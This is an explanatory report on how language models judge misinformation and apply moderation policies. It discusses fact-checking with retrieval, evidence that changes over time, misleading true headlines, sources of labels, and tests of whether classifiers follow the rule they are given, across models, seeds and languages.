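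## Judging misinformation when the text alone does not settle it

Suppose someone posts "A nurse at our hospital died four days after her flu jab." The nurse did die four days after the jab, because a bus hit her. Whether the post is misinformation depends on which question the platform is asking:

| Question | Answer for this post | What a classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim false? | No | A reliable record of what happened and when |
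| Is it unsupported? | Yes on the first evening, no once the hospital confirms the death and the dates | The evidence available at the time, and the option to answer that there isn't enough |
| Does it mislead? | Yes, because readers will blame the jab | The facts that the author left out, and an estimate of what readers will conclude |
| Did the author mean to deceive? | Unknown | What the author knew about the bus |

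A platform that removes only false claims would leave this post up, and one that bans misleading health content would take it down. A model trained on a dataset with a single "misinformation" label can't learn which rule to apply. *RCMN* (2026) separates misleadingness from falsehood. It defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context support, so a message can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. The causes it lists include fabrication, omission, attributing words to the wrong person and putting genuine material in the wrong context.

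Intention is the hardest of the four to establish. The same sentence could come from a colleague who had heard only the dates and was mistaken, or from a supplement seller who had read the accident report and was lying. CoPE avoids rules about truth and intention. A platform with a misinformation rule has to judge truth, but it can usually ignore intention when deciding about a post, because the post misleads readers either way. Intention matters more when the platform is considering a ban, and by then it may be able to see whether the person kept posting the claim after reading a correction.

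### Satire, quotation and opinion

A classifier has to identify what someone is claiming before it can check the claim. If a satirical site runs the headline "Flu jab now available in gravy flavour", the statement is false but nobody is supposed to believe it. A screenshot without the site's name could still fool people. The classifier therefore needs information about where the text came from and whether readers can see that source.

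A quotation involves two claims: that somebody said the words and that the words are true. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a viral post claiming that a video showed Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". The rating is about whether Musk said this, so a model that looked for evidence about Oreos would be checking the wrong claim.

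"The flu jab isn't worth the bother" is an opinion, but adding "because it never works" introduces a factual claim. Some comparisons are harder to classify as opinion or fact. PolitiFact gave a "Mostly False" rating to Mike Pence's statement that American abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's. Two lawyers could agree on what every statute says and still disagree about the rating, because they think different features of the law matter most.

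### Answering from memory or looking it up

A model can judge a claim from memory of its training, or it can retrieve sources and read them. DeVerna and colleagues compared the two approaches using 15 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. The standard models had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory, and reasoning before answering added little. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but the Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

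The models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact's articles. GPT-4o reached 0.90 with nine summaries per claim. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can reason well enough once they have the right information. But every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six closest summaries included the one for the claim being tested 98% of the time, so the model could copy the answer. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o with web search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Finding existing fact-checks is useful for false claims that keep coming back, but these results are weak evidence that a model can check a claim nobody has checked before.

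Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models from 2024 and 2025 evidence about each claim but no verdict on it. The claims were either supported or refuted. On one dataset, evidence raised the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 64% to 82%. On another, where judging a claim may require combining several pieces of evidence, its accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%.

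The position of the evidence in the prompt also mattered. The researchers placed it among unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. When the evidence came first, Llama 3.1 70B was right on at least 83% of the claims in the first dataset, whatever the length of the prompt. When it came about 70% of the way through a prompt of 8,192 tokens (several thousand words), accuracy fell to 64%, barely better than the 62% it scored with no evidence. Qwen3 32B's accuracy varied less, and that of newer models may vary even less, but there is no downside to putting the best evidence first.

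Search is most valuable for facts that have changed since training. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, including new chief executives, football transfers and revised drug labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, answered 23% of open questions correctly without search and more than 90% with it.

The remaining errors often came from reading too little. On 8 August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. It had searched once, received 18 results and opened none of them. Across seven model set-ups, answers based only on search snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened and cited a page. In a direct test of this explanation, Gemma 4 accepted 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right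 page itself, but none when the page was in the prompt. The small Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt. When it failed, the internal signal for the player's new club was often stronger at first, but the signal for the old club became stronger in the last layers of the network.

Good sources don't guarantee a correct answer either. *NewsBench* (2026) tested Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with web search, and only 58.9% of the responses from the model with the best sources were free of false claims. This is a strict standard, since a long answer fails if one detail is false. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports 88.1% average accuracy on single factual questions about the day's news, with Gemini 3 Flash wrong on about one question in 22 and GPT-5 on about one in seven.

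### When the correct label changes

In the first hours of a news story, the best answer is often that nobody knows yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise this, using 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. Each model judged a claim as real, fake or ambiguous three times, using the evidence available three days before the event made headlines, then on the day, then three days after. For example, if a minister's resignation made headlines on the 10th, the claim that the minister had resigned would usually be ambiguous to a model given only articles from the 7th or earlier. People set the correct label for each date according to whether the evidence available by then was sufficient.

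With only the early evidence, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 24%, because Llama kept declaring claims real or fake. Accuracy is misleading here, since a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 of 0.64, compared with about 0.30 for that program, is better evidence that it could tell the cases apart. With the later evidence, the best model, Qwen3 235B, was right 82% of the time. The evidence consisted of page titles, source names and dates, so the models were judging the news largely from headlines.

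Expert opinion can also change over years. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found 512 medical questions on which Cochrane's reviews of the evidence had reached a new conclusion. For example, a 2011 review of long-term antibiotics for preventing repeat urinary infections in children called for better trials. The 2019 update concluded that the antibiotics may help, though perhaps only a little. A 2012 post claiming that the treatment works would have been unsupported then but has some support now. Moderators would have removed it under a rule against unsupported claims, but not under a rule against false ones.

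Without search, eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 gave the outdated answer to between 32% and 41% of these questions. Random guessing would do so a third of the time, because the models were choosing among three labels (supported, refuted or not enough information). Stronger evidence of stale knowledge comes from the full set of 16,501 questions, where models scored lower on questions from every year after 2016 than on those from any earlier year, possibly because older findings have had more time to spread across the web. Fine-tuning on old labels could make the problem worse, since it teaches the model old answers without their dates.

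### Learning the style instead of the facts

A classifier fine-tuned to find misinformation may rely on an angry tone, just as one trained to find insults may rely on the word "idiot". In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 16 datasets by making such cues misleading. A language model rewrote the posts so that, for example, a formal tone went with one label in training and the other in the test.

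The average accuracy of DeBERTa, a small model trained on the labels, fell from 80% to 7%. A score so far below 50% means that the model was mostly following the tone. Of two prompted models, Mistral stayed at 54% and Llama 3 fell from 59% to 56%, but both scored poorly to begin with. Real cues seldom reverse so completely, so a deployed classifier would probably lose much less accuracy. Still, on one dataset of altered facts, choosing existing examples so that writing style misled the model reduced DeBERTa's accuracy from 98% to 14%. Training on paraphrases, neutral rewrites and factual summaries made the detectors more robust.

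A model could learn a source's politics in the same way. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited reliable outlets with left-leaning audiences, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. This doesn't show that the verdicts were biased. The prompts also named the person who made each claim, so a model could have judged the speaker instead of the statement. A developer can check for this by giving the model the same claim twice, attributed once to a Democrat and once to a Republican.

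### True posts that mislead

A classifier that judges truth perfectly can still miss a lot of harmful content. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) ran experiments on 18,725 people. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each affected their intention to get vaccinated. From the results, they predicted the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links from early 2021, then used Facebook's viewing figures to account for how many people had seen each one.

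Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more harmful per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from the University of Minnesota, unflagged stories implying that the vaccine was harmful reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged ones, a 46-fold difference. The most viewed story, from the *Chicago Tribune*, was headlined in part "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read far enough into the article to learn that.

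This is good evidence that posts which are not false can do more harm in total than false ones, but the 46-fold figure is less certain. An unflagged story may be false, because fact-checkers may never have looked at it, or it may be a fair report of a rare side effect, which could also put people off. Allen and colleagues measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and extrapolated from 130 headlines to more than 13,000. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) makes clear that their figure of up to 3 million extra vaccinations without this content is a rough calculation. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. A small effect can still matter when tens of millions of people see a headline.

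Removing the doctor story would have suppressed accurate news about a death that officials were investigating. Adding the missing fact is a better remedy, and a classifier with the full article can help find it. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. Their method, OMGuard, has a model write down what a reader would conclude from the preview, then what the article supports, and compare the two. For the doctor story, the model might write that a reader would conclude the vaccine killed him, but that the article supports only that nobody knew the cause. The model can then suggest a new headline with at most three extra words, such as "cause unknown".

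These are the results on 1,000 test previews, half of them misleading:

| System | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, prompted | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, prompted, with reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned on labels only | 75% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned with OMGuard | 88% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, prompted | 76% | 4% |

Reasoning made the small model treat harmless gaps as deceptive. OMGuard caught more misleading previews than any other model, but whether it is the best choice depends on how common such previews are. If 5% of 10,000 previews were misleading, OMGuard would catch 440 of the 500 and wrongly flag 1,520 fair ones. The large prompted model would catch 380 and wrongly flag 380 fair ones. The test leaves out difficult cases, because Li and colleagues kept only previews that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 had labelled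 the same way.

Every headline omits something, so an omission is not evidence of deception. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common types of omission, including missing background, comparisons, consequences and opposing views, and finds that one of them, simplifying complex issues, is more common in real news than in fake news. An omission misleads only if it changes what a reader would reasonably believe. Penn Engineering gives the example of a hugely popular Facebook story, published before the 2020 American election, about military ballots found in the rubbish, most of them for Donald Trump. The headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

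A conversation often has no full article to compare it with. *What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such cases, with 29,480 clips from 15 films and 151 rounds of a game in which players hide their roles. Each clip is labelled with one of six ways of handling information, including full disclosure, selective withholding, evasion and fabrication. The labelling system had access to the whole story, while the tested models received only the clip, which lasts at most 12 seconds. In one clip, from the 1935 film *Becky Sharp*, Becky tells Rawdon that she has something to sell, but a viewer can't tell from the clip alone that she is hiding what it is.

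Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni on the clips raised its macro-F1 from 0.24 to 0.39, but its F1 on selective withholding fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its recall on withholding fell from 47% to 16%, while its recall on full disclosure rose from 13% to 91%. This suggests that it now classified most people who sounded forthcoming as having told everything, which is a reasonable guess from 12 seconds of someone telling the truth. Two people who had the full evidence agreed with the benchmark's labels 86% of the time, so the labels are fairly sound, but most of the information behind them is outside the clip. More training on clips is therefore unlikely to fix the problem. A classifier needs a record of what the speaker knew, such as the inspection report a landlord had read before telling a tenant about the new boiler but not the damp.

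### Fact-checkers or Community Notes

Developers training a model to judge misinformation often take their labels from professional fact-checkers or from Community Notes, where X users write notes on posts and rate each other's notes. The main argument for fact-checkers is their method. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes their published principles, reliance on credible sources and several rounds of editing. Note writers are anonymous and may use emotional appeals or bad arguments. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) adds that note writers are unpaid and lack professional training, and recommends notes as a complement to fact-checking.

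Professional labels are still less definite than they look. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites an earlier study in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed 59.3% of the time. Grok 3, an earlier version of X's chatbot, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. A model that scores 0.90 against one outlet's ratings has therefore learned to match that outlet, and another outlet might well have rated some of the claims differently. PolitiFact's scale also combines two of the four questions, because a claim can get a lower rating for being wrong or for leaving out important details.

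Community Notes have the advantage of scale, since X has released more than 3.1 million of them, while DeVerna and colleagues could collect only about 25,000 PolitiFact ratings from 17 years. Each note is attached to a particular post, whereas a fact-checking article may address a more general version of the claim. Note writers also choose between "potentially misleading" and "not misleading", which is closer to what a platform needs for posts like the one about the nurse.

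Both sources contain too few true claims. Only 11% of PolitiFact's verdicts and 29% of those from Snopes, another fact-checking site, are "True" or "Mostly True", and X never displays notes confirming that a post is accurate. A model trained on these labels may learn to treat any claim that people check as false. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true. Grok can be wrong, but a second AI system agreed with about four in five of its verdicts in a smaller sample.

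"Not misleading" notes are a better source of true examples than posts without notes. X includes these notes in its public data but doesn't display them, and contributors had written 2,981 about the posts in the study. A post without a note may still be false. Of the posts that users had asked about, 84.4% had no note and only 3.3% had one on display, yet Grok judged nearly half of those with a clear verdict to be false.

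A sensible approach is to use notes for most of the training data and keep a smaller test set that several fact-checkers have labelled independently. The fact-checkers should answer the four questions separately and date each answer, because new evidence on 4 March may make the label "misinformation" wrong but would leave "unsupported on 3 March" correct.

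## Testing whether the model applies the rule it was given

A model can do well on a test set without using the rule in its prompt. Suppose a platform has one rule against swearing and another against insulting people, and tests a model on three messages:

| Message | Rule against swearing | Rule against insults |
|---|---|---|
| "You're a useless piece of crap" | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| "This printer is a useless piece of crap" | Unsafe | Safe |
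| "You're too stupid to use a printer" | Safe | Unsafe |

A program that always answers "unsafe" labels two of the three messages correctly under the swearing rule and two under the insult rule. Someone who saw only these two scores of 67% might think the program was a mediocre model that tried to follow its instructions. However, it gets both labels right for only one of the three messages. Its answer never depends on the rule, so it gets a label wrong whenever the two rules call for different ones.

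Most test sets can't expose this problem, because they give each message a single label that mixes several kinds of harm.

### Three criteria for the same message

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, ran a large version of this test in September 2026. They gave models one of three criteria at a time:

- **Surface expression:** a message is unsafe if offensive, violent, sexual or similar wording is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. One mild swear word is safe.
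- **Intention:** a message is unsafe if its author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour.
- **Practical instructions:** a message is unsafe if it contains methods or details that somebody could copy. Merely asking for them is safe.

"How do I kill a person and get away with it?" is therefore unsafe for intention but safe for instructions.

No existing dataset had a separate label for each criterion, so the researchers derived them with a method they call DECO (Diagnostic Evaluation of Content). GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored every message from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the criteria. The features were sensitive words, harmful subject matter, the author's support for what the message describes, step-by-step structure, vivid detail, and the author's distance from the subject, as in criticism or neutral reporting. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels:

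| Criterion | Unsafe if |
|---|---|
| Surface expression | words > 2 |
| Intention | subject > 3, support > 3 and support − distance > 2 |
| Practical instructions | subject > 3, and either steps > 4 or vividness > 4 |

The researchers tested four models on four public datasets. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on 20,000 messages from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments:

| Label | Accuracy | Recall |
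|---|---|---|
| Original combined label | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Surface expression | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Intention | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Practical instructions | 0.98 | 0.75 |

GPT-5.2 misses very few unsafe comments under the combined label but two thirds of them under the intention label. Its accuracy is still higher under the intention label because comments that are unsafe by that label are rare.

Zhang and colleagues then compared each model's answers under two criteria. Same-label pair accuracy covers the messages for which both criteria call for the same label, and different-label pair accuracy covers the rest. In both cases, a model gets credit only if it is right under both criteria. For intention and practical instructions, the results were:

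| Model | Civil Comments, same label | Civil Comments, different labels | Toxic-Chat, same label | Toxic-Chat, different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 25% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 29% | 59% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 28% | 43% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 31% | 56% | 15% |

Random guessing would get both labels right for 25% of pairs, and a model that ignored the criterion would get none of the different-label pairs right. GPT-5.2's accuracies of 91% and 98% mean that it got both labels right on at least 89% of Civil Comments. Its failures are concentrated in the few comments that need different labels under the two criteria, so they have little effect on its average over all comments.

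Toxic-Chat consists of messages people sent to a chatbot, some of which ask for harmful information without containing any. Llama labelled a question about killing someone unsafe under both criteria, even though its prompt included the rule that a request alone doesn't count as instructions.

The models responded to the criteria to some extent. When the choice was between surface expression and intention, GPT-5.2 got 74% of the different-label pairs in Civil Comments right but only 46% of the same-label pairs, mainly because models flagged mild language under the surface criterion. At least one model flagged a complaint that *Fast and the Furious 9* was "a load of shite".

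### Labels that come from another model

These results depend on labels from GPT-4.1, so any mistakes it made are treated as correct answers when other models are tested. To check the labels, five people with a background in language processing labelled 200 messages under all three criteria, without seeing the DECO labels. Their majority label matched DECO's on 82% of messages for surface expression, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 70%, 71% and 83% of the time. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers left out "uncertain" answers when they compared people with DECO, but such an answer could count as a disagreement between two annotators.

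Even a modest rate of labelling errors can distort recall when unsafe messages are rare. Gemini's scores imply that at most about 11% of the Civil Comments sample was labelled "unsafe" for intention. If 4% of comments really were unsafe and GPT-4.1's scores wrongly added another 7%, a perfect model would have a measured recall of 4/11, or 36%, which is close to GPT-5.2's 33%. Nobody knows whether the errors were this common, but the possibility makes the low recall weaker evidence.

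In one published example, a commenter argued that Canada should stop admitting Somali immigrants, whom the comment described as poor and often violent. The comment scored 8 for harmful subject, 4 for support and 0 for distance, which made it unsafe for intention under the formula. The models were prompted to judge whether the author endorsed or encouraged "sensitive behaviours". The comment is prejudiced, but a model could have followed that prompt correctly and still answered "safe". The human annotators had much longer guidelines with examples, so their agreement with DECO doesn't show that the models' shorter prompts were clear. The formula for instructions could also classify a survivor's vivid account of an attack as unsafe, even if the account gave no instructions.

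Label errors probably don't explain the results on Toxic-Chat. If 84% of the intention labels and 98% of the instruction labels are right, both are right for at least 82% of messages, and a perfect model would score far above 17%. The pattern also held when the thresholds in the formulas were made stricter or looser.

Gemini's exact figure of 7% is less certain, because its published results on Toxic-Chat are inconsistent with Qwen's. Gemini's accuracies and pair scores are possible only if the label based on surface expression differs from the label based on the instructions for more than 80% of the messages, while Qwen's are possible only if the two differ for less than 65%. Perhaps some messages are missing from one model's results. Llama's 6% supports the same conclusion and doesn't have this problem, although newer models have since replaced all four.

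### Changing the rule and keeping the message

Another way to test a model is to delete only the rule that a message breaks and see whether the model now labels the message safe. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tried this with DynaGuard 8B, a policy-conditioned model. On an ordinary test, DynaGuard was the most accurate of the four models they compared, at 82%. But when they deleted the relevant rule, it correctly switched to "safe" only 36% of the time. Qwen3 4B, a general model half its size, did so 64% of the time, or 82% if it reasoned first.

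Reordering the rules reduced DynaGuard's accuracy to 74%, while Qwen3 with reasoning stayed at about 77%. The paper introduces a competing safety model, so its choice of tests and models to compare may not be neutral. Qwen3 without reasoning had an F1 of only 0.27, so part of its 64% may come from passing messages regardless of the rules.

Changing the rule should change a model's verdicts in a predictable direction. In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, Dragomir (2026) tested models on the HateCheck sentences using seven definitions of hate speech. One basic definition covered explicit abuse of a protected group, while another, based on Croatian criminal law, covered only public incitement to violence or hatred. A model that applied the narrower definition should flag fewer sentences. The error counts imply that the number of flagged sentences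 fell from 2,791 to 2,343 for Qwen2.5 7B but rose from 2,980 to 3,054 for Llama 3 8B.

Accuracy scores would have led to the opposite conclusion, that Llama followed the rule better than Qwen. Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% under all seven definitions, while Qwen's fell from 87% to 81% under the Croatian one. But Dragomir kept the original HateCheck labels throughout, so Qwen may have lost points for applying the definition it was given. When a test changes the policy, the messages also need to be relabelled to match it.

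Permissions seem to be particularly difficult for models to apply. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models with rules for a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed, so a general insult broke the shopping rules but not the esports ones. The models had trouble changing their decisions when the rules allowed something they would normally flag.

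In the same benchmark, models also had to name every harm in a message. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1 but 0.54 on macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so it mostly reflects common harms such as insults, which appeared in 575 of the 1,400 messages. Macro-F1 weights every harm equally, so drug abuse counts as much as insults even though it appeared in only 34 messages. The gap suggests that the model often caught the insult and missed the rarer harm, but a score based on 34 examples is imprecise.

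A stricter measure gives credit only when every label is right. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) used it for the internal test on which gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the company's Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Such scores understate how often a model is right on each policy. If a model is right 85% of the time on each of five policies and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 44% of the time.

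Newer models appear to handle changing policies better. *AdaGuard* (October 2026) introduces a safety model with 4 billion weights that scored 88.2 on a test with changing policies. Gemma 4 26B, a general model without safety fine-tuning, scored 88.8. However, these ordinary scores don't measure how often a verdict changed when a single rule did. For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested existing safety models on 28 variants of a policy and still found them brittle.

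### Different systems, different decisions

If a platform doesn't supply a rule, its choice of system largely determines the rule. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems from 2024 and early 2025: moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, and the general models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They built more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups from templates such as "All [group] are [insult]". Some sentences also called for action against the group, and others were neutral or positive.

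On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap was wider for some targets, such as "woke people", where the average was 0.94 with Mistral's service and 0.42 with OpenAI's. Attacks on groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation generally scored higher than the same attacks on groups defined by education or interests. Many policies would justify some of that difference, because they protect people for their race but not for being animal rights activists.

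Scores from different systems aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so a text that scored 0.5 would count as hate speech on OpenAI's service but not on Mistral's. The general models had no single cut-off. Claude and GPT-4o, for example, labelled almost everything containing certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they gave it.

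The services' scores for the positive sentences reflected different assumptions about what hate speech is. Mistral's service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. When a sentence used a slur for Black people but called them great, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's from 0.02 to 0.14. A platform could defend either approach, but it should choose one deliberately.

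Fasching and Lelkes left out a definition of hate speech to measure how each system interpreted the term, so their results don't show that the systems would disagree as much when applying a written rule. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the full Bluesky policy, the two models agreed fairly well even on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.78. This study used different models and real posts, so the comparison is loose, but a shared policy probably helps models agree.

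### The same system trained twice

Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data can also label the same message differently. Fine-tuning depends on a random seed, a number that sets the starting values of any newly added weights and the order of the training examples. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained a small toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the published model. On 34% of the test messages, at least two of the 35 gave different labels. They kept 16 versions of a second classifier, and at least two of those gave different labels on 24%.

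Those figures rise with the number of versions, since a single version that differs is enough to create a conflict. The average rate of disagreement between two versions is more useful to a platform. It was 8.3% for one classifier and 6.9% for the other, so retraining with a new seed would change about one decision in 12 to 14, even with the same policy and training data.

Some of these conflicts reflect how hard the messages are to classify, because the versions disagreed more about messages that had divided human annotators. But the versions also disagreed about some messages that all the annotators had agreed on. Conflicts were more common for text about LGBTQ people than for text attacking women or men. For one classifier, the rates were about 35% and 30% respectively.

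Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who tosses a coin, and argue that it violates the principle that restrictions on speech should follow a rule. One reply is that a deployed model at least gives identical messages the same verdict more reliably than a group of moderators does. But when a user appeals, the random seed may be the best explanation for the verdict, and nobody can discover this by examining one model. The classifiers were derived from RoBERTa, a 2019 model, and the published version of the main one was only 58% to 68% accurate on three of the four datasets. More accurate models should have fewer conflicts of this kind.

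Prompting avoids retraining, but the output can still vary from run to run. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses words, and setting it to zero should in principle remove the randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether models refuse harmful requests. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same response in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The wording varied far more than the decision to refuse, for which a single run at temperature zero was 98.7% reliable. Classification may be more or less stable than refusal, but this is easy to check.

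### Recurring errors

A wrong verdict has many possible causes, and the same accuracy score can hide any of them. These errors come up repeatedly in the research on moderation:

| Error | Sign | Probable cause | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a word | The model flags swearing at a printer as an insult | The word and the label often appeared together in training | Keep the word and change the target |
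| Merging different harms | The model treats a request for instructions as instructions | It judges general harmfulness instead of the stated criterion | Apply two criteria to one message and count different-label pairs |
| Enforcing a missing rule | The verdict stays "unsafe" after the rule is gone | Training on a fixed list of harms | Delete only the rule that the message breaks |
| Ignoring a permission | The model flags insults on a forum that allows them | Safety training outweighs the prompt | Add a permission and relabel the messages |
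| Depending on position | The verdict changes when the rules change places | The model relies on where a rule appears | Shuffle the rules |
| Missing the rarer harm | The model reports an insult but not the threat beside it | Few training examples of the rarer harm | Use messages that break two rules and score each label separately |
| Confusing quotation with endorsement | The model flags a reply that repeats abuse to condemn it | It doesn't separate the writer's view from the quoted words | Keep the quotation and change the writer's response |
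| Inventing a missing fact | The model gives a confident verdict on "I know where you live" | The prompt doesn't allow "not enough information" | Add and remove the fact that decides the case |
| Treating groups unequally | The same sentence gets different verdicts for two protected groups | The name of the group acts as a cue | Change only the group |
| Deciding at random | The verdict changes when nothing else has | A borderline case, or variation between runs | Repeat the run, and retrain with another seed |

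The cause is only probable until someone tests it. If a model flags "This printer is a useless piece of crap", it may be reacting to the word "crap", or the prompt may not have said that insults need a human target. Adding that requirement to the prompt would distinguish the two explanations.

### A testing procedure

A platform can run most of these tests without access to a model's weights. For the rule against insults, the procedure might look like this:

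1. **Write minimal pairs.** Each pair consists of two messages that differ only in a fact that matters under the rule, such as "My boss is a useless piece of crap" and "My boss called me a useless piece of crap". Count the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. Add some pairs in which the difference shouldn't matter, such as swearing at a printer and swearing at a kettle, because a model that reacts to every small change is also failing.

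2. **Change the policy.** Run the same messages with the rule deleted, with a new exception and with a new prohibition on something normally harmless. A person should relabel the messages for each version before seeing the model's answers. When testing a deletion, count only messages that the model flagged while the rule was there. Otherwise, a model that never flags anything will get a perfect score.

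3. **Reword the prompt.** Paraphrase the policy and shuffle its rules without changing what they require. Record how many individual verdicts change as well as the average accuracy.

4. **Repeat the runs.** Send the original prompt five times as a baseline. If this changes 2% of the verdicts and a paraphrase changes 3%, the wording may have had very little effect. For a fine-tuned model, train several versions with different seeds and compare their decisions on the same messages.

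5. **Break down the results by group.** Report false positives and false negatives separately for the people whom messages target and, where the test data includes it, for the people who write them. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) used minimal pairs for this, adding explicit or implied signs of a speaker's ethnicity to a message, and found that these signs could flip the models' hate-speech verdicts. In Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation*, a researcher who audits commercial services recommends involving marginalised communities and campaign groups when correcting such differences. They can also point out pairs that look equivalent to the testers but aren't.

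The last step needs more messages than people often expect. If a model wrongly flags 10% of 100 harmless messages about one group, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a 14% rate for another group could easily be due to chance. With 400 messages per group, the margin falls to about three points.

These tests deliberately contain many difficult cases, so their error rates don't predict how often the model will be wrong on the platform. Estimating that still requires a random sample of real messages. The platform should also keep some pairs out of the prompt and the training data, and rerun the whole set whenever the supplier releases a new version of the model.

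## Moving a classifier to other languages and cultures

A classifier that passes all these tests in English can still fail in Nigeria, either because it doesn't understand the language well enough or because it applies another society's norms. The word "aboki" could cause both failures. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A model that knows only the friendly meaning may allow an insult posted in Lagos. Another may know both meanings but treat the insult as too mild to remove, because nobody who labelled its training data had heard it used to hurt someone. More Nigerian text would supply the missing meaning, but the platform would still have to decide whose judgement to follow on how severe an insult must be to be removed.

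### Telling the two failures apart

A developer can separate the failures by asking the model two questions about each post. The model explains what the post means, and native speakers check the explanation. In a separate request, the model applies the rule, and the developer compares its verdict with labels from people in several countries:

| Explanation | Verdict | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
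| Wrong | Differs from local labels | The model doesn't understand the language |
| Right | Differs from local labels but matches another country's | The model applies another society's norms |
| Right | Matches no country's labels | The prompt is unclear, or the model is reacting to something else |
| Wrong | Matches local labels | Luck, or a cue such as a swear word |

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) uses a similar design for insults in Bangla. Reviewers record whether a model has understood each insult, and a separate experiment compares the model's offensiveness scores with those of five native speakers.

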